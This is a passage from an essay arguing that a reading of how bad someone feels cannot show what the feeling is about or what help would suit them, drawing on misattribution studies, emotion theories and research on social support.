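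In a laboratory experiment, Dutton and Aron told male students to expect either a painful electric shock or a mild tingle. A woman sat nearby, apparently waiting for a shock too. The men who expected pain were more attracted to her. Their average ratings were 3.4 and 3.7 out of 5, depending on which shock she seemed likely to receive, compared with 2.7 and 2.9 for the men who expected a tingle. The men who expected pain also reported less anxiety than men who expected the same pain with another man nearby.

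Dutton and Aron suggested that these men had relabelled some of their anxiety as attraction. But in *Romantic attraction* (1977), Kenrick and Cialdini criticised such experiments for overlooking the possibility that company reduces fear. A man may like the woman more because she makes a frightening wait easier. She would then be a real cause of how he feels about her, and he would not be misattributing anything.

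### Attraction when people know why they are aroused

Kenrick, Cialdini and Linder (1979) tested the misattribution explanation directly in four experiments. As they expected, people in a frightening situation attributed their arousal to the situation, not to the confederate. None of the experiments reproduced the increase in attraction that Dutton and Aron had reported. FORRT's *Some evidence for heightened sexual attraction under conditions of high anxiety*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists their paper as the only replication of Dutton and Aron, with the outcome "failed".

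Some later studies found that fear increased attraction. In *Arousal and Attraction* (1989), Allen, Kenrick and colleagues used a method based on Dutton and Aron's and added groups whose attention they directed to the real source of their arousal. If misattribution caused the effect, this reminder should have removed it, but it did not. Allen and colleagues proposed that arousal strengthens whatever response someone is already inclined to make. This would also explain a series of experiments in which startled men disliked a male experimenter more than calmer men did, while startled women liked a male experimenter more. Encouraging participants to blame their arousal on a pill or a noise made little difference.

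In the meta-analysis *Arousal and Attraction*, Foster and colleagues (1998) found that arousal increased attraction even when its source was fairly clear. Experiments that varied how clear the source was suggested a larger effect when it was ambiguous. The researchers proposed that arousal automatically affects how attractive someone seems, and that people correct for this when they know where the arousal came from. In their own experiment, keeping people mentally busy interfered with the correction. This resembles the experiment by DeSteno and colleagues, in which people who enjoyed mental effort overcorrected for their anger or sadness.

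Someone may know that a bridge is making their heart pound and still find a stranger more attractive because their heart is pounding. The bridge study alone would be weak evidence for this, but many other experiments support it.

### Leftover arousal from exercise

Arousal fades slowly, so someone who has just exercised may feel fully recovered while their body is still aroused. According to Dolf Zillmann's theory of excitation transfer, the remaining arousal can then intensify their response to something new.

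Zillmann tested this with Joanne Cantor and Jennings Bryant in *Enhancement of experienced sexual arousal in response to erotic stimuli* (1975). They began by identifying three phases of recovery from exercise. In the first, people were highly aroused and knew that exercise was the reason. In the second, they were still considerably aroused but thought they had recovered. By the third, their bodies had recovered. In the main experiment, different people watched an erotic film in each phase, and those in the second phase found it the most arousing.

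The timing makes this stronger evidence of misattribution than the bridge study. If arousal alone had produced the effect, it should have been greatest immediately after exercise. Instead, it was greatest when people were still aroused but no longer connected their arousal with the exercise. The result does not show that people turned neutral arousal into a new emotion, because the film was already erotic.

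Another experiment came closer to Schachter's original idea. Researchers unobtrusively exposed people to positive, negative or neutral concepts and had them exercise or sit still. They then asked how people felt, either immediately or after a delay. Those who had exercised and answered after a delay gave the most extreme ratings, in the direction of the concepts they had seen. The result was still a more positive or negative feeling, not an emotion about a particular person or event.

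The version of the claim that has held up is that leftover arousal can strengthen a reaction to something else, especially when people have lost track of where the arousal came from. Suppose the lift is broken and Ben climbs six flights of stairs to the meeting. He feels recovered by the time he sees the slide a few minutes later. The stairs may be one reason he is so angry, but he is angry about the slide. An observer who looked only at his heart rate might easily think he was angry about the stairs.

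### The weather and life satisfaction

All these experiments concern arousal, not valence. Leftover arousal might make Ben's anger more intense without making the stairs unpleasant. Evidence about whether people also mistake the source of pleasantness and unpleasantness would be more useful for premise 3.

In 1983, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore phoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People reported lower satisfaction on rainy days, but the difference largely disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore concluded that people consult their current mood when they judge their lives, unless something suggests that the mood has another source. On this account, the rain causes a bad feeling, and the person treats that feeling as information about their life.

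Drawing attention to the weather raised ratings on rainy days but did little on sunny ones. People may look harder for an explanation of a bad mood than of a good one.

The original 1983 study had only about 14 people in each group. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless compared life-satisfaction ratings from more than a million Americans, collected over five years, with the weather on the day of each interview. Most weather conditions were unrelated to the ratings, and the few significant effects were tiny. Rain therefore does not ordinarily distort people's judgements of their lives nearly as much as the 1983 study suggested.

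This does not rule out every part of the theory. Weather could affect judgements of life only by changing mood, and perhaps it rarely changes mood enough to matter. In 2017, Stevie Yap and colleagues tested whether mood affects life satisfaction in nine studies, and found much less influence than the earlier research implied. People's judgements of their whole lives may be unusually stable because they can draw on years of knowledge about their work, health and relationships. Ben has less information when he decides whether a colleague's email is rude, so his mood could have more influence there, but the weather studies did not test this.

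Misattributed valence is therefore possible, but its most famous demonstration has held up badly. The claim that people constantly attribute bad moods caused by rain to their lives is therefore poor support for premise 3.

### From the timing of a reading to its object

Suppose Ben's reading on a perfect valence sensor dropped from 0 to −4 at 10:14, just as the slide appeared. The timing alone doesn't show that the slide caused the drop. His coffee could have worn off, or he could have remembered his brother's unpaid loan. If the sensor recorded the same drop whenever a researcher showed Ben that slide at a randomly chosen moment, the evidence that the slide caused it would be much stronger. But that still wouldn't show what he felt bad about. He could have been angry that the slide left out his name, or embarrassed by a mistake in his chart.

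Cause and object can also differ without misattribution, as they do for Chloe and for the woman who read about her mother's ring in an email, neither of whom is mistaken about the cause. Such cases are common, because people worry about the future and learn about past events every day, and they do not depend on any of the disputed experiments.

But an observer could often work out the object from the cause in such cases. Anyone who read the email would probably guess that the woman was upset about the ring. So premise 3 is true if it means that the cause does not determine the object, but false if it means that the cause is never good evidence of the object.

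How well a feeling's cause indicates its object depends on how often the two differ, and the misattribution experiments cannot provide that rate. In one experiment, researchers gave participants adrenaline under the pretence of testing their eyesight. In another, they showed a film when participants no longer thought that earlier exercise was affecting them. They used these methods because such mistakes are hard to study otherwise. Kenrick and colleagues' participants, who faced an obvious threat, identified the cause correctly.

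Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's valence falls sharply 100 times in a year. In 90 cases, the most noticeable event just beforehand was a cause, and in 80 of these the person also feels bad about that event. An observer who always guessed that the feeling was about the event would be right at least 80 times. That would be very useful, although the observer could not tell from a single reading of −4 whether it was one of the exceptions. If the person felt bad about the event in only 30 of the 90 cases, the observer could be wrong most of the time.

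The rate probably varies between people and between days. Someone who has slept badly, is ill or has drunk too much coffee has more influences on their feelings that are unrelated to what they are thinking about. An average from healthy students in a laboratory might therefore overstate the rate for a patient with chronic pain. The rate also depends on how precisely the observer describes the object. "Something in the meeting" will be right more often than "the missing name on the fourth slide", but is less useful to anyone who wants to correct the slide.

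### When people are wrong about their own feelings

Asking Ben would avoid much of this guesswork, but people can also be wrong about why they feel as they do. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices with plausible theories, as an outside observer would.

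People who make mistakes like these are wrong about the cause of a feeling, not its object. A man on the suspension bridge can more easily say who he is attracted to than why he is so attracted to her.

Russell's account connects the two questions more closely, because it identifies the object of a feeling with whatever the person takes to be its cause. Suppose Esi, who woke at −4 with nothing in particular wrong, blames her partner's silence at breakfast and begins to resent him for it. She is wrong about what caused her low mood, but she now has a feeling about his silence. If he apologised and started talking, her resentment might disappear while her mood stayed at −4.

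People can also misidentify the object of a feeling. Someone may sincerely say they are angry about the washing-up, but find they are just as angry after their partner has done it. They may then realise they were angry about a forgotten birthday. The partner could not have learned this from the first answer, and a valence sensor would have shown only that doing the washing-up had not helped.

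## Constructed emotion and where the object comes from

Constructionist theories make it easy to understand how the person who thought they were angry about the washing-up could then realise it was the birthday. On these theories, people build emotions out of more general ingredients, including core affect and learned concepts, and the emotion gets its object as they build it. Basic emotion theorists hold that a few emotions, such as fear and anger, are evolved responses, each with its own pattern of changes in the face, body and brain. If they are right, a good enough sensor could detect more than valence, so the argument might seem to depend on which theory is correct.

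### How core affect gets an object

On Russell's account, core affect can occur without an object. Esi, who wakes at −4 with nothing in particular wrong, feels bad, but not yet about anything. In *The CODA Model*, Lennie and Eerola (2022) review emotion theories for music research and quote Russell's view that a change in core affect evokes "a search for its cause". The change also makes things of the same valence easier to notice and remember, which probably biases the search. At −4, Esi will more readily think of her overdraft than of her holiday, even if the overdraft has nothing to do with how she feels.

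Russell distinguishes core affect from affective quality, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a thing seems. Someone can judge a thing pleasant without any change in core affect. For example, Ben could see that a birthday card is charming and feel no better. His anger involves both, because he feels bad, the slide seems bad to him, and he takes the slide to be the reason he feels bad. A feeling gets its object when the person attributes their core affect to something in this way. Russell also describes emotional meta-experience, a person's conscious experience of having a particular emotion, which can include beliefs and plans as well as core affect.

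Lennie and Eerola report two criticisms of putting all feelings on a single valence axis. A single axis seems unable to explain mixed emotions, and it does not predict what people will do, since fear and anger can be equally unpleasant but lead to different behaviour. Russell replies that people can perceive several affective qualities at once. A woman leaving her job, for example, might find the farewell speech touching and her empty desk sad. Russell keeps the single axis by placing the mixture outside core affect, so a measure of core affect would miss it. Other psychologists propose several kinds of valence, in which case a single number would leave out part of the valence as well as the object.

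### Prediction, bodily signals, concepts and action

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gave a fuller account of the process in *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016). On her theory, the brain's main job is to manage the body's needs by predicting them.

Suppose Chloe is standing outside the exam hall. Her brain uses her experience of other exams to predict what is about to happen and what her body will need, and her heart speeds up before she has seen a question. When signals then arrive from her body and the corridor, her brain registers any difference from the prediction as an error and can revise its model. In *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, West, Mulligan and Lindquist (2026) explain that the valence in core affect comes from predicting that something will be good or bad for oneself, and the arousal from predicting a need to act or pay closer attention.

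On this theory, core affect is necessary for an emotion but not sufficient. The brain also has to categorise the signals, using a concept the person has learned from experience and from other people. Chloe's brain categorises hers as fear. According to *Understanding Emotions*, the brain categorises signals to identify them, infer what caused them and put a plan of action into effect. Chloe's plan might be to reread her notes or walk out of the building.

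These steps overlap, because the concept already shapes the prediction. In Schachter and Singer's theory, people look for an explanation once they are aroused, whereas in Barrett's the explanation starts to form before the heart speeds up. Her theory therefore does not depend on unexplained arousal, which researchers had much trouble turning into an emotion.

### One racing heart in two situations

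In *The Role of Interoceptive Sensibility and Emotional Conceptualization*, Ventura-Bort, Wendt and Weymar (2021) note that someone might categorise a pounding heart as happiness when meeting a romantic interest and as exhaustion during a race. A valence readout might distinguish these two, since happiness is probably more pleasant than exhaustion, but two unpleasant emotions are harder to tell apart this way.

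Suppose Chloe is outside the exam hall, afraid of the exam. Her heart is beating 110 times a minute and she is at −4. The next day she opens an email from her landlord, who is keeping her deposit because of a stain that was there when she moved in. She is angry with the landlord, but her heart rate is again 110 and she is again at −4.

Barrett and Simmons (2015) describe the brain as working roughly according to Bayes' theorem. Past experience supplies the prior probabilities, and sensory signals turn them into beliefs about what is causing those signals. Applied to Chloe, this gives:

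P(explanation | signals, situation) ∝ P(signals | explanation) × P(explanation | situation)

Here "∝" means "is proportional to". Suppose that, at Chloe's desk, the prior probability is 0.9 for a dishonest landlord and 0.1 for a threatening exam. If a racing heart and a bad feeling are equally likely on both explanations, the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. Even if the signals were twice as likely with the exam, the landlord would still have a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured such probabilities in anyone's brain. But the example shows how, on this theory, the situation can settle what a feeling is about when the bodily signals cannot.

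The theory explains the kind of emotion better than it explains the particular object. *A two-tier model of abduction* (2025) treats core affect as an involuntary registration that something in the body has changed, and categorisation as an inference to its most plausible cause, "such as anger or fear". But even if Chloe's brain categorises the change as anger, that does not identify the landlord as the object. The concept of anger supplies what philosophers call the formal object, a slight, while the particular object has to come from the email and from what she knows about the flat. A valence sensor does not record the concept or the email.

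People also differ in how finely they use emotion concepts, which psychologists call emotional granularity. Someone with low granularity may use "bad" for sadness, anger and guilt alike. Ventura-Bort and colleagues asked 131 people to complete questionnaires about themselves and to report their emotions while looking at pictures and in daily life. Those who believed they were good at detecting their bodily and emotional states distinguished more finely between negative emotions. This is modest evidence, because the result is a correlation, it relies on what people believe about themselves, and 112 of the participants were women. It also does not mean that people with low granularity lack objects for their feelings. A friend would learn more from "I feel bad about the exam" than from "I feel anxious", even though "bad" is not a precise emotion word.

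*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) criticises Barrett's theory on different grounds. It argues that her emphasis on signals from inside the body fits poorly with the evidence about James's theory, and that she leaves out rewards and punishers. It favours Edmund Rolls's theory, in which a reward or punisher produces an emotional state that gives the person goals to act on. On Rolls's theory, we would naturally look for the object of Chloe's anger in the loss of her deposit, without asking which concept her brain had applied. A reading of −4 would still not show that her anger was about that loss.

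### Whether each emotion has a bodily fingerprint

If basic emotion theory is right, anger should have a fingerprint in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and other largely involuntary functions. This pattern of activity could vary a little between instances of anger but would still identify the emotion. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* describes a looser version of this view, in which instances vary more but still have a typical pattern that distinguishes anger from other emotions. Constructionists expect much more variation, because shouting in anger and sitting still in anger place different demands on the body.

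*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of adults without clinical conditions. Each study induced an emotion, for example by showing a film or harassing the participant, and compared bodily measurements with a baseline. This gave 739 effect sizes for anger, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and a neutral state, well over a third of them for anger.

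On average across the emotions, 59.4 per cent of the participants' bodily measures increased, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied a good deal. For 54 per cent of the effects, at least 30 per cent of the variability reflected real differences between results rather than sampling error. The method of inducing the emotion explained little of this variability.

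Siegel and colleagues also trained a program to classify emotions from several bodily measures at once. It identified anger fairly well, but it also labelled other emotions as anger nearly as often. They had first tried programs that grouped the results without being given the emotion labels. Those groups barely matched the emotions, scoring about 0.07 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. However, the data violated an assumption of that method, so the poor match is weaker evidence than it seems.

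There are other reasons for caution. Most studies had recorded only a few measures, so the researchers estimated more than half the values for the classifier, which could have blurred a real pattern. The psychologist Robert Levenson has argued that many laboratory methods produce emotions too weak to show their distinctive patterns. The analysis also favoured Barrett's theory, and she was one of its senior authors.

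Her side's hypothesis is also hard to refute. Siegel and colleagues complain that defenders of fingerprints can blame any variation on poor methods or on people controlling their emotions. Yet their own hypothesis is compatible with anger having no distinctive pattern, and also with it having one, as long as that pattern is only a statistical summary. They compare such a pattern to the average middle-class American family of 2014, which had 3.13 members although no actual family did. A pattern that appeared in nearly every instance of anger and hardly ever in anything else would count against their hypothesis.

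*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* offers some evidence for the opposing view. Healthy older adults watched short videos chosen to produce five emotions. The analysis identified recurring bodily states without using information about which video was playing, and the states still occurred more in some emotion trials than in others. However, everyone saw the videos in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself may have contributed to the difference.

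The lack of agreement between studies is probably the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to build a sensor that identifies emotions. Siegel and colleagues describe two experiments, from 2010 and 2013, that used the same music and films. In each, bodily patterns distinguished the emotions among the participants, but the patterns differed between experiments. A device that relied on the patterns from the first experiment could not be trusted to identify emotions in participants from the second.

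### What faces show

Much of the support for basic emotion theory comes from studies of facial expressions. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) describes the best-known study, in which Paul Ekman and his colleagues asked people from a preliterate community in Papua New Guinea to show how they would look if, for example, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, and people from the community recognised expressions that Americans had posed. Many psychologists concluded that anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness have universal facial signals.

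A requested pose shows what people think an expression looks like, which may differ from what their faces do when they are grieving. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on both questions for these six emotions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They considered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019). They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people often express the same emotion in different ways, and the same expression often accompanies different emotions. A scowl can also mean that someone is confused or concentrating.

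Barrett and colleagues tested whether an expression is reliable and specific enough to diagnose an emotion, a stricter standard than beating chance. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, two prominent basic emotion theorists, had written in 2017 that there is "no one-to-one correspondence" between sets of facial movements and experiences of emotion. So the two sides disagree partly about how to interpret the variation. Basic emotion theorists attribute a smile in anger to something added to the emotion, such as politeness, whereas constructionists count it as one of the ways anger looks. In a reply to a newspaper article by Barrett, Keltner and a co-author defended the evidence for universality and said that the dispute belonged in scientific journals.

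Research in other societies has made it harder to defend the strong claim that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies with the Hadza, who live partly by hunting and gathering in northern Tanzania. The researchers found little evidence for the claim.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* tested whether detailed situations would produce more consistent facial expressions. Actors posed for photographs in response to scenarios that evoked 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. If the same were true of everyday faces, Chloe's fear might sometimes be recognisable from camera images, but Ben's anger would be harder to recognise. But actors may aim for originality, so their faces could vary more than those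 of people who are not performing.

The situation also affects what observers see. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett shows a photograph of a woman's face that takes on a different emotional meaning once the reader learns that she is Serena Williams after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Someone who has watched the match knows both that she feels triumphant and what she feels triumphant about.

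Recording facial muscle activity with electrodes would help little here. Siegel and colleagues excluded such recordings from their analysis partly because the two muscles most often measured, one in the brow and one in the cheek, generally track valence rather than particular emotions.

### Classifying emotions from brain activity

Scientists once hoped to find fear in the amygdala and disgust in the insula. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) explains that both regions are involved in these emotions but are neither necessary nor sufficient for them. Researchers now look for patterns across many regions. Kragel and LaBar argued in *Multivariate neural biomarkers of emotional states are categorically distinct* (2015) that such patterns separate emotional states into distinct kinds. Basic emotion theory seems to predict this.

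Critics reply that a classifier can succeed even if instances of anger share no single brain state, as long as each instance is closer to the average for anger than to the average for any other category. Suppose one angry person has a faster heart rate, another has sweatier hands and a third has higher blood pressure, while sad people show none of these changes. On average, all three measures are slightly raised in anger. A classifier that used this average could identify all three people as angry, although no two of them had the same response and none matched the average. The same could happen with brain activity.

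*Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* (2020) raises a problem with how researchers choose their material. They typically start with categories such as anger and fear, pick film clips or stories that separate them as clearly as possible, and then train a classifier to find the same categories. Good results may therefore be weak evidence about everyday cases, such as Ben's mixture of anger and embarrassment. Frye and Lindquist add that different people can have different patterns of brain activity for the same emotion, even in the same context and with similar intensity, valence and arousal. In their view, the concept of anger unites its instances.

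These replies count more against treating a classifier's pattern as the essence of anger than against using the classifier. If a program could reliably tell anger from fear in new people and situations, a nurse or an employer would not need to care whether the pattern was a fingerprint or a statistical summary. The practical difficulty is showing that the program works outside the experiment in which researchers trained it.

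Two unpleasant emotions can affect memory differently even if neither has a signature. West and colleagues describe several experiments in which people remembered disgusting pictures better than frightening ones. Basic emotion theorists suggest that people evolved to pay attention to signs of disease for longer because these are subtler than physical threats. West and colleagues instead propose that such effects will vary with the situation, the person's culture and the concepts they use. Their model still needs testing, but under both explanations something besides valence affects what people remember.

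### What each theory implies for a sensor

The theories give different answers about how much a better sensor could add to a valence reading.

| Theory | What makes a feeling anger and not fear | Where its object comes from | What an ideal sensor on the face and body might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic emotion theory | An evolved response with its own typical pattern | The thing or event the person is responding to | Valence, arousal and the kind of emotion |
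| Russell's account | The person's perception of their own state, with no single mechanism behind it | Whatever the person takes to have caused their core affect | Valence and arousal |
| Barrett's theory | The concept the brain uses to categorise the signals | Past experience, the concept and the situation | Valence, arousal and perhaps some statistical evidence of the kind |

On Barrett's theory, a complete recording of the brain would in principle include the concept, since the brain does the categorising. But researchers would still have to work out which part of the recording concerned the landlord.

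Basic emotion theory is more favourable to sensors. Even if it were entirely correct and someone built a perfect detector of its six emotions, the detector would not show what an emotion was about. It could distinguish Ben's anger from Chloe's fear. It might class Ana's grief as sadness, and it would probably have no category for Dev's guilt, which is not among the six. Siegel and colleagues list things that could make a person angry, including a driver who cuts in, an unfaithful partner, overcooked fish and a roof that leaks on treasured photographs. The detector would report anger in every case, so its output could not show whether the person wanted an apology from a partner or needed a roof repaired.

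The same is true of responses that are almost certainly partly innate. In *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions*, a discussion on the LessWrong forum, one commenter asks why laughing could not be innate if vomiting is. That is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks culture explains everything about expression. But even if all humans laugh the same way, nobody can tell from a laugh what the joke was.

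So the argument does not depend on the theory of constructed emotion. Premise 2 requires only that people can feel equally bad about different things, which basic emotion theorists have no reason to deny. If Barrett is right, the problem extends to more elaborate sensors, because even a full set of bodily measurements may not show which emotion someone has. If she is wrong, a better sensor might identify the formal object, such as danger or a slight, and an observer would then know more about what help to offer. The sensor could identify the particular object as well only if the body had one pattern for anger at a manager and another for anger at a brother, which neither side proposes.

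## Why knowing that someone feels bad does not show what would help

Even if a sensor could identify what Ben was angry about, a helper would still have to decide whether to calm him down, go with him to see the manager or leave him alone. Premise 4 is that what would help a person, and what they want changed, depend on what their feeling is about and how they appraise it. "Help" can mean making someone feel better this evening or doing them good, and the two can conflict.

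### Four questions about a low reading

A reading of −4 leaves four questions open:

1. What is the feeling about?
2. What would raise the reading?
3. What would be good for the person?
4. What does the person want changed?

The table gives plausible answers for the four people.

| Person | What it is about | What might raise the reading tonight | What might be good for them | What they want changed |
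|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | her father's death | a film, or a sleeping pill | time to mourn with people who knew him | she wants him back, which nobody can arrange |
| Ben | the manager taking credit | a run, or a drink | a fair record of what he did | his name on the work |
| Chloe | tomorrow's exam | permission to miss it | sitting it well prepared | her chances of passing |
| Dev | his lie to a friend | hearing that the lie did not matter | a friendship in which he can be honest | his friend knowing the truth and forgiving him |

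Being allowed to miss the exam would probably cheer Chloe up at once, but she could lose a place on a course as a result. Dev's score might drop to −5 while he confesses, although he wants to confess and will probably be glad he did. People can also want things that are bad for them. If Ben wanted his colleagues to see the manager humiliated and got his wish, he might lose his job.

Ana may not want anyone to remove her grief. She might take a pill that let her sleep but refuse one that made her cheerful at the funeral, because that would seem to her like not caring that he had died. A helper who aimed only to raise her score on the measure would have no reason to prefer the first pill.

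Premise 4 is weakest for the second question, because a brandy or an early night might raise all four readings a little. It is much more plausible for the third and fourth questions, and for the question of which remedy would raise the reading most.

### Wanting an unpleasant emotion

Someone at −4 may not want to feel better. Tamir, Chiu and Gross point out in *Business or Pleasure* that psychologists have usually assumed people try to change their emotions in order to feel better. Maya Tamir and her colleagues have tested whether people sometimes want an unpleasant emotion because it is useful.

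In *Hedonic and instrumental motives in anger regulation*, Tamir, Mitchell and Gross (2008) found that people about to play a confrontational computer game preferred activities that would make them angrier. To test whether anger improved performance, the researchers randomly assigned participants to become angry, become excited or stay neutral, and then had them play two games, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Anger*. The angry participants killed more enemies than the others in the confrontational game, but did no better in a game about serving customers. Excitement is also high in arousal, so arousal alone probably does not explain the advantage.

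If this carries over to Ben, he might prefer to stay angry until he has spoken to his manager. A colleague who calmed him down beforehand would raise his reading but take away anger he wanted to keep. But shooting at enemies in a game is very different from talking to a manager, who can respond to anger by becoming defensive. The experiment is better evidence that people can want to be angry than that anger would help Ben.

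People may also think anger would be useful and still not want it. In Tamir, Ford and Gilliam's *Evidence for utilitarian motives in emotion regulation*, participants prepared for a negotiation. Those motivated to confront the other person expected anger to be more useful than did those motivated to collaborate. But only participants who were motivated to confront and expected to earn money for doing well wanted to make themselves angrier. They seem to have wanted anger for what it could get them, not for its own sake.

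Riediger (2015) reports that, outside experiments like these, people wanted to maintain or strengthen a negative feeling, or to dampen a positive one, on an average of 15 per cent of the occasions when researchers asked. Because this figure combines both kinds of wish, people may have wanted to feel bad on far fewer occasions. It is therefore usually right to assume that a person at −4 would like to feel better.

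Riediger gives the examples of someone who works up anger before an argument and someone who tries to be sombre before delivering bad news. Both have a use for the feeling. Ana does not need her grief for any task. If she wants to keep it, her reason is more likely to be that it fits her loss, and experiments on useful anger do not test that kind of reason.

### Matching support to the need

Researchers who study social support look more directly at what helps. Dunkel Schetter and Folkman (1987) quote a 1981 definition in which support can consist of emotional concern, practical aid, information about the environment, or information that helps people evaluate themselves. Ana may need emotional concern. Ben could use practical aid, such as a colleague who will confirm that he made the chart, and Chloe could use information about what the exam covers. Dev might want a friend's honest opinion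 about how serious his lie was.

According to the optimal matching hypothesis, support improves how people appraise and cope with a problem only to the extent that it suits the problem's demands. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* traces this idea to work by Cohen and Hoberman in 1983 and by Cutrona and Russell in 1990. A common version is that advice suits problems people can control and comfort suits those they can't. *Social support* (2011), a review of the field, also discusses when attempts at support go wrong.

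Evidence from married couples gives the hypothesis only limited support. Sixty married people told their spouses about stressful events, and observers rated how controllable the events were. Spouses offered information most often when the person had a lot of control over the event. But of the five types of support studied, information was the only one that people evaluated differently depending on how controllable the event was.

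Shu, Bolger and Ochsner (2021) compared two unpleasant emotions in *Social Emotion Regulation Strategies Are Differentially Helpful for Anxiety and Sadness*. Appraisal theory links anxiety to a threat and sadness to a loss that cannot be undone, so they expected help with changing the situation to suit anxiety, and help with seeing it differently to suit sadness.

In one study, 100 people each described one event that was making them anxious and one that was making them sad, and rated how helpful advice and emotional support would be for each, from 1 to 9. For the events making them sad, they rated emotional support as more helpful (7.11) than advice (6.43). For the events making them anxious, they rated the two about the same (6.93 and 7.05).

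Another 88 people read some of these descriptions and made the same judgements on the writers' behalf. They expected advice to be clearly better for anxiety (7.91 against 6.78) and emotional support for sadness (7.99 against 6.68). The contrast between the two emotions was about three times as large in their ratings as in the writers' own. The comparison is not exact because the readers saw only 40 selected events. Still, it suggests that even someone who knows which emotion a person has may rely too much on a rule such as "anxious people need advice".

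These ratings were only expectations, so in a second study Shu and colleagues arranged for people to receive help. They recruited people who were anxious about money and people who were sad about losing a close relationship. They trained others to write letters to these participants, either suggesting ways to change the situation or encouraging them to think about it differently. The 131 people who completed the study rated how helpful the letter they received was on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings, adjusted for differences in anxiety, empathy and the habit of rethinking situations.

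| Type of letter | Anxious about money | Sad about a lost relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the situation | 5.07 | 4.65 |
| Thinking about it differently | 4.39 | 5.33 |

In both groups, the letter that suited the emotion scored 0.68 higher, a little under half a standard deviation. The overall pattern was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but neither difference was significant on its own. The pattern was not significant without the adjustments the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.092). When people judged the letters again about a month later, the adjusted pattern was similar and just significant (p = 0.038). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that it matters whether the letter suits the emotion.

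Everyone in the anxious group had money problems and everyone in the sad group had lost a relationship, so the study cannot separate the effect of the emotion from the effect of the situation. This matters little for premise 4, because a valence readout includes neither the emotion nor the situation. It matters more that the researchers did not match the two groups on how bad they felt. A direct test would recruit people with the same score on the Feeling Scale and see whether they benefited from different kinds of help.

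People also sometimes misjudge what will help them. Shu and colleagues describe earlier research in which people preferred to imagine a good outcome for frightening pictures and to accept the outcome shown in sad ones. The strategies they expected to work did not always work, especially for sadness. In another experiment, people looking at unpleasant pictures felt less distress when their romantic partner chose a strategy for handling their emotions than when they chose one themselves. But a study with a therapist in the partner's role found the reverse. So Ben's answer to "What do you want?" is good evidence about the fourth question but less reliable evidence about the second and third.

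### Choosing what to do

How much it matters to know what someone feels bad about depends on how much harm the wrong help does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that help is worth 10 if it fits what the person feels bad about and −4 if it doesn't. General kindness, such as making someone a cup of tea and listening, is worth 3 whatever is wrong. Asking what is wrong before helping subtracts 1, because it takes time and may be unwelcome.

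In the earlier invented example, grief and anger were the most likely explanations of a strongly negative reading, so a helper who acts on either one has a 0.286 chance of being right.

| Action | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if it is grief, or as if it is anger | 0.286 × 10 + 0.714 × (−4) | 0 |
| Offer general kindness | 3 in every case | 3 |
| Ask, get an accurate answer, then help | 10 − 1 | 9 |

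Without a reading, every guess has a 0.25 chance of being right and an expected value of −0.5. A strongly negative reading makes the best guess slightly better, but still worse than kindness and much worse than asking. After any other reading, the best guess is fear or guilt, with an expected value of 0.67, and asking is again the best choice. The readout therefore has no value for a helper who already knows that the person is in one of the four situations, because asking is best whatever the reading is.

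In the example, a helper who correctly guesses "anger" also knows what the anger is about. Without that knowledge, the guess may even be worth less than 0. A helper who wrongly guessed that Ben was angry with his brother would be right about the emotion but still offer the wrong help.

The result depends on the penalty for mismatched help. The worse-matched letters in Shu's second study still scored above 4 ("somewhat helpful"), so a penalty of −4 is too harsh for a thoughtful letter from a stranger. That penalty is more realistic for expensive or intrusive help, such as a complaint to Ben's employer that he never asked for. The best guess would beat kindness if mismatched help were worth more than 0.2, but it would beat asking only if mismatched help were worth more than 8.6.

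Answers can be inaccurate too. Suppose the answer leads to matched help with probability *q*, and to mismatched help otherwise:

expected value of asking = 10*q* − 4(1 − *q*) − 1 = 14*q* − 5

Asking is worth 6.2 when *q* = 0.8. It is worth more than kindness whenever *q* is above about 0.57, so the answer does not have to be perfect. Kindness could be the better choice for someone who is too distressed to talk or does not trust the person asking.

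The readout is much more useful when the helper does not know whether anything is wrong. Imagine an office in which 5 per cent of people are in one of the four situations. Asking someone who is fine achieves nothing and has a value of −1, so asking everyone has an average value of 0.05 × 9 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.5 per person. Suppose that 70 per cent of the people in trouble give a strongly negative reading, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. About 65 per cent of the people who give that reading are then in trouble, and asking them has an average value of about 5.5 per person.

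A readout can therefore justify paying attention to someone and being kind to them. It can show whom to ask, but not what they will say. In this example, it would also miss 30 per cent of the people in trouble, and its benefits depend on the people in the office not minding having their feelings measured.

### Wanting something to happen in the world

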